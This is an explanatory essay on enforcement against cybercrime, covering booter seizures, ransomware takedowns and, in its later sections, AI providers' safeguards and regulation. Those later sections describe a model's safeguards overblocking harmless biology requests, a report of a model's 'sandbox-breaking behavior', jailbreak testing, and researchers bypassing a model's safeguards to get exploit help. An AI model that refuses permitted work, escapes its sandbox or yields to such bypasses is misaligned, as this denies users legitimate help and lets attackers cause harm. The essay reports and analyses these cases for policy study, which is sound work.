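A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with traffic until it stops responding. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and can cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online exams and disconnect opponents from games.

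*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest operation against booters up to that time. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains (website addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then in business. Police in the United States and Britain also arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week, but bias in the operation's favor is not much of a worry because their results are unflattering to it.

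The seized domains sent visitors to a warning page run by the researchers, which recorded 20.7 million requests. A web analytics company supplied estimates of earlier traffic and traffic to new sites. The researchers also read 1,704 forum posts and collected about 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, half of them within 42 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, but many customers did not follow. The original sites had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the replacements had 80% to 90% less traffic.

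Vu and colleagues counted attacks using four sources. Two were networks of decoy servers, which record attacks without passing them on and look like the badly configured machines that booters exploit. The other two were alerts from a security company's customers and the attack totals that booters publish to impress buyers.

| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after it | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
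|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy servers) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot (decoy servers) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT (customer alerts) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues estimate the fall at 20% to 40%. The last column converts their model coefficients into percentages, which gives a slightly wider range. The NETSCOUT row covers only UDP attacks, the kind most closely associated with booters. Other attacks in the NETSCOUT data also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only the change in the booters' totals is informative, because the totals themselves are so much larger than the others.

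These estimates are uncertain, and the true fall for Hopscotch could plausibly have been anything from 3% to 62%. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, and in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, two of the four sources recorded a significant drop. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on what the police achieved. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, after which the Hopscotch count rose above its earlier level.

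The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources. AmpPot's best estimate is a fall of about a third, but its data are also compatible with a 9% rise. The other three sources show no real fall.

Attacks recovered even though the seized booters lost most of their visitors. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks in the booters' own totals, survived both waves but did not grow much faster than before. Most of the recovery came from small new booters, and some customers may have switched to other methods of attack. After a smaller takedown in 2018, however, large surviving booters took over the customers of the seized ones. Police can therefore remove half the sellers in a market and still leave customers with plenty of choice.

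The operation may have had slower effects that would not show up in a six-week count of attacks. On Hack Forums, a popular site for beginners, users claimed much less often than five years earlier that booters were legal or that the police ignored them, and fear of arrest was more common. One operator wrote the day after the first seizures that the income was risky and unsustainable. Another later offered the booter's source code for sale.

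### Warnings in search results

Britain's National Crime Agency had tried a much cheaper method from December 2017 to June 2018, buying Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for terms related to denial-of-service attacks. They warned that such attacks were illegal and could lead to prosecution. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the apparent effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

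The comparison with other countries makes this better evidence than a fall in Britain alone would be. However, the advertisements reached people in Britain, while the researchers counted attacks *on* Britain. That count reflects the advertisements' effect only if British customers mostly attack British targets, which seems plausible for attacks related to exams and perhaps some games. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe later had mixed, short-term effects, so other police forces should not expect the same spending to bring six quiet months.

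If the advertisements worked, it was probably because many customers did not know they were about to commit a crime. The warning reached them while they were looking for a seller, and the police did not have to identify anyone. In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. These attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but nearly all the interest faded within about a week of its peak.

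### Networks of infected computers

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, often to send spam or spread more malware. Police and security companies can attack it by redirecting traffic between the infected computers and their control servers, persuading hosting companies to disconnect those servers, or seizing the equipment and arresting the operators.

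*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which Edwards and others modelled how much spam came from each internet provider before and after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and booter takedowns had a similar result. Takedowns that included a seizure worked best over the long term. Some effects spread to other regions, where a takedown could reduce crime or increase it.

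Seizures may work better than redirecting traffic, which leaves the operators with their software, their money and knowledge of what to fix. Ife and colleagues warn that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild a botnet that is harder to take down. Using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, they followed three malware operations that the authorities had targeted in late 2015. They found displacement, and also defiance, in which operators carried on regardless. One of the three, Upatre, spread software for stealing bank details. Arrests and seizures in Moscow that November targeted its partner operation. Malicious downloads dropped suddenly worldwide at about the same time, but the timing doesn't prove that the arrests caused the drop.

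### LockBit's servers and its reputation

In February 2024, police dismantled the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit. LockBit supplied the software and took 20% of each ransom. The hackers who carried out the attacks, known as affiliates, kept the rest. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* attributes 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. Police could not reach the gang's leader, who was in Russia, so they targeted its business instead.

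The operation, called Cronos, took control of the gang's systems, including the website where it published stolen data. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, by the US intelligence office CTIIC, adds that the authorities arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 7,000 decryption keys. Victims could use these keys to unlock their files without paying a ransom, whatever happened to the gang.

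The police also set out to damage LockBit's reputation. RUSI, a British defence think tank, explains that a criminal group has to persuade victims that paying will get their data back, and its members that the work is worth their time. The National Crime Agency used LockBit's own website to announce the takeover, and in May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named and sanctioned its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. He had been confident enough of his anonymity to offer $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

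The seized records gave victims reason not to pay LockBit and affiliates reason not to work with it. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, and some of the decryption tools it supplied did not work. Of its 194 affiliates, up to 114 had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. LockBit apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and announced that it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but he stayed and built 127 more attacks.

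By May, LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, and the gang had 69 active affiliates left. These are the agency's figures on its own operation, but Tech Monitor, citing the cryptocurrency tracing company Chainalysis, reports a 79% fall in payments to LockBit. According to GI-TOC's *The LockBit takedown*, the gang had relaunched within days and filled its new website with old victims and attacks by other groups. It never fully disappeared, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses 51 negotiations with victims from a later leak of the gang's management system.

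Many affiliates found another gang to work with. RansomHub, which appeared the same month as the takedown, took in hackers from LockBit and from BlackCat, a rival that had collapsed in early 2024 after cheating its affiliates. By the end of the year, RansomHub had claimed more victims than any other group. If LockBit was responsible for a quarter of attacks and its activity fell by 73% everywhere, total attacks should have fallen by about 18% unless other gangs made up the difference. No fall of that size lasted, and a year after the operation, Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly that ransomware had "plateaued, but not decreased".

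Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend judging an intervention's effect on a group separately from its effect on the whole criminal market. Cronos badly damaged LockBit but did much less to ransomware as a whole. For a while, the market split among more groups. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025, while the ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 68% to 57%. By early 2026, the number of groups had fallen to 71 and the top ten's share had risen to 71%, as the surviving groups absorbed hackers from those that had disappeared.

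### More attacks, but fewer ransoms

Ransom payment figures are more encouraging. Chainalysis had expected ransoms in 2024 to exceed the 2023 total, but they dropped in the second half of the year, and TechTarget reports that police action played a critical part. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the total at $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The company expects to find more payments from 2025, which could raise that total to $900 million or more, so payments may not have fallen again that year.

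The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, but gives the increase on the year before as 45% in the text and 32% in a headline box. Gangs appear to be attacking more organisations for about the same money.

One reason is that fewer victims pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates of the share who did.

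| Year | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 28.8% |

The decline in the share of victims who paid began before the LockBit operation, so the police cannot have caused all of it. The sharp drop in 2025 may also be partly overstated, because several gangs reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists, which adds names to the count without adding payments. Even if the entire 50% rise in claimed victims was fake, the true share for 2025 would be about 43%, still well below the year before.

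Other data differ on the size of the change. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey, 48% of victims whose files had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports the lowest payment rate ever among the company's clients in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% paying when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. The samples differ because Coveware's clients have all hired a specialist to handle the extortion. Victims' reasons to pay also differ, since those with encrypted files may need a key to reopen their business, while victims of data theft get only the attackers' promise not to release the data.

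Better backups probably explain much of the trend, because a company that can restore its files doesn't need a decryption key. Security software also stops more attacks before they do serious damage, and regulators discourage payment. None of this depends on catching anyone. However, backups don't help a company whose data the attackers threaten to publish. Before Cronos, many advisers told such victims to pay because they assumed LockBit had a financial reason to keep its word. Coveware now uses the police's discovery as evidence that this advice was wrong. So enforcement may have contributed to the refusal to pay, by showing victims that paying didn't guarantee LockBit would keep its word. In Becker's terms, it reduced the gain from the crime but left the probability of conviction roughly unchanged.

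Harm can stay high even when ransom payments fall. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion, more than twice the total ransom payments Chainalysis recorded worldwide that year. After victims refused to pay, some gangs also contacted the victims' employees and customers.

### Arresting individuals

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues compared arrests with other measures in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* They collected the names of 12,250 victims that 134 ransomware groups had posted up to March 2024, and looked for changes after 29 interventions by police and others. In 12 cases the group had already stopped or changed its name, often because an arrest or sanction takes so long to prepare. Of the 17 groups that were still active, seven stopped, eight continued and two changed their names.

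Arrests alone were not especially effective. Of the three active groups that faced only an arrest, one stopped and two continued. In 2021, police arrested six people connected with the gang Cl0p, apparently its money launderers. The gang had posted 66 victims before the arrests and posted 464 over the following years. Interventions that took down the group's website appear to have worked better. Five of those eight groups stopped, compared with two of the nine whose websites stayed up. Of the four groups that faced both a takedown and an arrest, three stopped posting victims and one, LockBit, continued.

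This surprised people in the field. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed had said that taking down these websites would be mainly symbolic.

The numbers are small, though, and the study has no good comparison group. It tests whether more than zero groups stopped, but ransomware groups often stop anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware brand in 2022 lasted 70 days, so some of the seven would presumably have disappeared without police action. Groups that continued appeared to have fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data on LockBit end two weeks after the takedown, which is too soon to judge its effect.

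Arrests still keep a particular offender out of business. But Vu and colleagues point out that in a market with many sellers, arresting one may simply help his competitors. An arrest probably does more when the person is hard to replace, such as the only developer who understands a gang's software.

Displacement is rarely complete, and offenders usually lose something when they move. Meurs and colleagues describe a study of 220 drug sellers who moved to a new dark-web forum after police closed the old one. Most started again under new names and so gave up the reputation that had brought them customers.

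### Young offenders

British police pursue the operators of booters but mostly try to deter the customers, many of whom they believe are minors. Officers have replied to people asking for attack tools on Hack Forums and made a small number of home visits to people who had registered with fake booters.

Customers' behaviour suggests that many were beginners who did not expect police attention. Only about 2% of visits to the seized booters came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, more than 60% of transactions on one service for disguising bitcoin payments involved such precautions. Customers who don't try to hide may well stop using booters when they learn that the police are watching.

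Meurs and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Bada and others at the University of Cambridge of warning letters, police visits and workshops for people at risk of committing cybercrime. Participants generally reported less offending afterwards, but they had an obvious reason to say so because the police had just contacted them. The finding therefore needs support from data that participants can't influence. It does fit what Mears and Stafford say about experience. A visit from an officer could easily change how a teenager who has bought two attacks sees the risk, because he has little experience of getting away with crime, whereas a man who has spent ten years in ransomware without being arrested has good reason to think the risk is low.

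Several of the Japanese suspects who allegedly used chatbots for hacking were 14 to 17 years old, and two said they simply enjoyed it. They seem better candidates for an early warning than the staff of a scam compound. But warnings work only if someone notices teenagers before they do serious damage, and AI may shorten the time between their first experiment and their first big attack.

### When a six-week effect is worth paying for

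The first wave of booter seizures prevented at most about 120,000 of the attacks that Hopscotch would otherwise have recorded, or about 5% of a year's total. This assumes that the drop of 20,000 attacks a week lasted the full six weeks. To keep attacks down all year, the police would need eight or nine operations as effective as the first, and the second wave gives little reason to expect that.

Police can get more from a takedown's short effect by timing it well. Demand for booters rises during school holidays and at Christmas, when more people play games, so police have often acted in December. In December 2024, they seized 27 booters. Repeated operations also make it harder to run a reliable booter business, because operators lose customers each time they move and have difficulty advertising. Vu and colleagues think steady pressure could eventually turn booting from something any teenager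 can buy into a crime that requires skill. They would count that as a success even if committed attackers carried on.

Meurs and colleagues similarly recommend frequent small operations, with varied methods so that gangs can't prepare. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, argues that even short disruptions spare many potential victims while a gang rebuilds. This is a reasonable case for doing more, particularly where arrests are impossible, but none of these studies measured what the operations cost, so it is hard to say whether the next million pounds should go to another takedown or to helping hospitals back up their files. The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware* reported that in 2024 the British government had provided no new money for disruption campaigns, although they had shown better results than its other measures against ransomware.

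AI could make disruption less effective, because disruption works largely by making criminals spend time and money on rebuilding. If an AI agent can set up a new website and rewrite the malware overnight, a seizure sets the gang back less. Access to company networks is already cheaper. Chainalysis reports that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of AI-assisted tools. A gang's reputation is harder to rebuild with software, which is one reason to expect operations that damage it, like Cronos, to lose less of their effect than server seizures alone.

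Attacking a criminal's reputation works only if he needs one. The man who poses as the retired woman's bank relies on the bank's reputation and has none of his own to lose. But the people who sell him stolen phone numbers or a chatbot built for fraud depend on repeat customers, and the police may be able to scare those customers away without finding the sellers.

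## Controls on AI models, and the case for punishing misuse instead

The man who poses as the retired woman's bank can ignore an indictment from a country he never visits. The company whose model writes his messages is harder to ignore, because it receives his requests before she loses any money and can refuse them without knowing his name or asking his government for help. But a provider that refuses criminals also refuses some honest users, and a criminal it refuses may try another model.

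### From sign-up to response

A provider's controls start when someone opens an account. Opening one often takes only an email address and a payment card, which reveal little about the person. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

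Other controls act on the request. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company writes rules that separate allowed from blocked content, then trains the classifier on examples produced from those rules. The purpose of a request is often unclear, so Anthropic adds a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A user who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, but a wider margin also blocks more honest users.

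Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In its June launch announcement, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks. A provider that detects an attack can ban the account.

Bans matter because no classifier catches everything. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider bans him after five blocked requests, his chance falls to about 5%. But if he can open 20 accounts for free, he can make 100 attempts again, and his chance returns to 63%. A ban therefore does little when new accounts are cheap. Identity checks make them more expensive, though criminals can avoid the checks by buying other people's accounts.

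A provider can also report a user to the police, but most blocked requests would be poor evidence. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,100 flags, of which 99 are correct. Police who received them all would spend nearly all their time on innocent people, so someone at the company has to decide which cases are serious enough to report.

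A high threshold for reporting users to the police also has risks. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the attack, but the ban clearly wasn't enough, and nobody outside the company knew about it.

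### One model at two levels of access

When a criminal's request looks just like a researcher's, it may help to ask who is making it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions, and organisations must apply to use it. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and most biology research. An older, less capable model answers the blocked requests instead.

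Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
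| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, and a testing firm must provide proof of its work, such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. All tiers forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it sees a violation.

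Documents can establish someone's identity much more reliably than a classifier can infer his intent. An applicant who sends a false passport also commits an offence that is easier to prove than most hacking. But Anthropic relies on the organisations' word for some of the security measures, and vetting cannot rule out a dishonest employee at an approved firm.

Vetting also favours established firms. A small testing company without an accreditation or similar proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers who only want to protect their own software can have Mythos 5.2 scan it through a separate product, without joining the programme.

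### Stopping attackers and blocking researchers

The published tests of Fable 5's safeguards are encouraging. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. An external partner sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards, and the model complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

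It is hard to tell how many harmful requests succeed in practice, because a provider can count the requests it blocks but not the harmful ones it fails to recognise. Surveys of victims fill a similar gap in fraud data, but criminals are unlikely to answer honestly about their use of chatbots, so tests by outside experts are the nearest substitute.

The safeguards' effect on honest users is easier to measure. At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without switching to the weaker model. That figure understates the effect on biologists, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August the company rewrote its rules and cut biology blocks by about 85%. In early tests in November, Fable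 5.2 had 40% fewer biology blocks, 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1. If the rate of biology blocks did not change between August and Fable 5.1, it is now about 9% of the launch rate.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is plausible, since a better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones. But a company under pressure from annoyed customers has a motive to believe it. After the August change, Fable 5 still couldn't do professional biology research or drug development, and researchers in those fields need vetted access.

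Honest users also give up some privacy. Anthropic says it logs each time a person views the stored data and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. But the government can ask for any data Anthropic still holds, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems. This would let large companies keep more of their privacy, but it probably wouldn't help individuals.

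### What a criminal does after a refusal

Blocking a request prevents a crime only if the criminal then gives up or fails. The share of AI-assisted crimes that safeguards prevent is therefore a product of several chances, like the probability of conviction:

share prevented = P(uses a supervised model) × P(safeguard stops the request) × P(cannot manage without it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three chances are 60%, 90% and 20%. Safeguards then prevent 10.8% of the crimes. A classifier that never missed anything would raise this only to 12%, but the same safeguards would prevent 54% if criminals had no alternative to the supervised model's help. So a provider can have excellent safeguards and still prevent little crime. These numbers don't show that safeguards work better than policing, because a 0.36% chance of conviction may deter more than 0.36% of offences.

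Open-weight models are the most important alternative, since nobody can ban a criminal from a model on his own computer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that gap is still roughly the same, a safeguard on the strongest model mostly delays misuse, and its value depends on what defenders do in those months. Anthropic also tries to block distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers, because the copy might have similar abilities and no safeguards.

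The events of June 2026 illustrate the problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers bypassed some of its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government imposed its restrictions on 12 June. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Claude Opus 4.8, which answers cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable, could also identify them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often.

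Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and it had a strong reason to play down the flaw. If the comparison is right, the government took Fable 5 away from every user for nearly three weeks to stop criminals from getting something that other models could give them.

Some criminals don't need to get past safeguards because they can buy chatbots sold for crime. Williams, in *Acting in Self-Defense*, puts the price of two of these, FraudGPT and WormGPT, at roughly $200 a month, which a fraudster who expects to steal $10,000 can easily afford. Safeguards on mainstream models still matter if they leave him with a worse tool, but how much worse depends on what he wants to do. For example, a model several months behind the best can still write a polite message that pretends to be from a bank.

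### The case for regulating use

Some people think governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development largely alone. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for this in the most detail. It invests in AI companies, including Mistral and xAI, so rules on developers could cost it money. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* says the firm wants a market people trust because its funds last 10 to 20 years. Large AI companies that support regulation have a financial interest too, because rules that only they can afford to follow would protect them from competitors.

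*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) starts from the principle that the law punishes a crime whatever tool the criminal used. Someone who attacks a person with a hammer is punished for the attack, but no special law governs how companies make hammers. Fraud is equally illegal with or without AI, and rules for developers do not change the fraudster's liability.

This is correct about what the law says, and it is a good reason not to create a new offence every time criminals adopt a new tool. But a law can apply to someone without being enforced. English courts sentence about one person for every 1,140 frauds, and they cannot sentence someone whose government will not hand them over. The hammer is also a selective example, because governments regulate how companies make cars and medicines as well as how people use them, usually because the harm would be too serious to wait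 for.

The liability guide calls regulating development "a bank shot" because it targets harm indirectly, while punishment targets it directly. It asks whether we are more likely to prevent fraud by prosecuting fraudsters or by making everyone who builds a tool assess how others might misuse it. An assessment that nobody acts on would indeed prevent very little. But the comparison would be fairer if it also considered the low odds of prosecution and the safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests.

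a16z admits that regulating use works only if the authorities enforce the law, and that without enough money, staff and expertise the rules become "paper tigers". Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to provide all three. That would help against offenders at home, but it would not make foreign safe havens extradite anyone.

The firm also wants courts to presume that the user, rather than the developer, is liable for what he asks a model to produce, unless the developer designed the product for wrongdoing. If several parties were at fault, each would pay only its own share of the damages. Suppose the retired woman sued over her loss of 10,000 and a court found the fraudster 90% responsible and the AI company 10%. The company would pay her 1,000, and she would have to collect the other 9,000 from the fraudster, who cannot be found. This may still be fair to the company,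 but it leaves the victim with most of the loss.

On overblocking, a16z has the stronger argument. The liability guide argues that a developer who fears liability will refuse whole categories of requests, making the product much less useful. It accepts that developers can change a model and users can't, which might seem a reason to hold developers responsible. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, although no court had held Anthropic liable for a user's crimes. Anthropic removed most of those blocks within two months, so overblocking need not be permanent. A company that faced ruinous damages for failing to block one harmful request would have been slower to remove them, which is a strong argument against making developers pay for everything their users do.

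Controls on models also burden small firms. Perault says startups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as large companies can. Legislators have largely responded by exempting small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exempt company might still build a dangerous model, particularly for a narrow purpose such as designing proteins. The rules may also affect startups indirectly if the models they build on refuse more of their requests.

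Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated quickly. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The published figures for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released three months later, imply that training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This weakness grows as training becomes more efficient. The remedy is to revise the thresholds and use them only to decide which models to examine more closely. The European Commission can already designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk.

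Defining a dangerous model is harder than defining a harm. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so defences belong mainly outside the model. This is largely right for fraud, as Shavell's theory suggests. It is less convincing when an anonymous user asks for a working attack on a power grid, because that request has few innocent explanations.

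Even experts disagree about borderline cases, as the government and Anthropic did in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Those are sensible criteria, and the dispute might have ended sooner if both sides had already agreed on them.

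The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The roadmap would have a federal office test models for their ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and would require developers to publish basic facts about their models. It also says AI adds no new risk from hackers on balance, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, since the gains may go to different people. A large bank can buy better defences, while a small charity may not know it needs them.

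Williams takes almost the opposite position. He would license models that can attack systems on their own, the way governments license explosives and narcotics. The scheme would include audited access logs, a financial guarantee and criminal liability for deliberate leaks. The guarantee is a good idea because someone can then pay when the offender can't. But explosives are hard to make and can be used only once, whereas anyone can copy a leaked model at almost no cost, so licensing would have to prevent the first leak.

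### What the law asks of developers

Three laws already set duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose a systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
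| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | For the main duties, those with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

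None of them requires a provider to check its users' identities or report suspected criminals to the police. They mostly address catastrophic risks and let the provider choose its safeguards, so a provider could comply with all three and still do little about ordinary fraud.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June that told prosecutors to give priority to hacking with AI, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), it also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity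 Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to license models. Ten days later the government used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. So a government without a law on dangerous models may still use other powers to restrict them, with no published standard for when it will do so.

Congress has considered more formal rules. A 269-page House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft from September would also override state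 laws, but it goes further than the House draft by creating a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Higher penalties for crimes committed with AI

Legislators who prefer to punish misuse can also raise the penalties for it. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise the maximum fine for some frauds to as much as $2 million when the offender used AI.

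The retributive argument for heavier penalties is that one person with AI can harm many more people. American sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences for frauds with larger losses and more victims, so a court can take the extra harm into account without asking which software the offender used. As with other crimes, a heavier penalty doesn't deter an offender who doesn't expect to be caught.

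A penalty tied to the use of AI would also require prosecutors to prove that the offender used it, and the best proof is often the provider's record of his requests. This would give criminals another reason to use an open-weight model, which leaves no such record. And if most fraudsters soon use AI for something, even if only to correct their spelling, the special penalty will become the usual penalty for fraud.

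### Enforcing the rules on providers

Rules for providers need enforcement too, but regulators know which companies to watch. Auditing four companies twice a year takes eight audits, while individuals in England and Wales suffer more than four million frauds a year. A large AI company has an office, assets that a court can seize and employees who may report it. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas fraud cases in England and Wales that lead to a charge take more than 626 days on average to reach that point.

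Even a regulator that can find every offender needs penalties large enough to deter them. California's $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered by the state's main duties. Europe's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is at least 15 times as large relative to revenue. If weaker safeguards brought in an extra $20 million a year, a company that cared only about money would choose them even if it were certain to receive one California fine. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than that fine.

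Providers also need the police. A company can ban someone who sells stolen accounts or applies for vetted access with a false passport, but that person can keep trying until the police arrest them. The police need the provider's records, and they will get fewer useful ones if companies respond to privacy complaints by deleting everything immediately.

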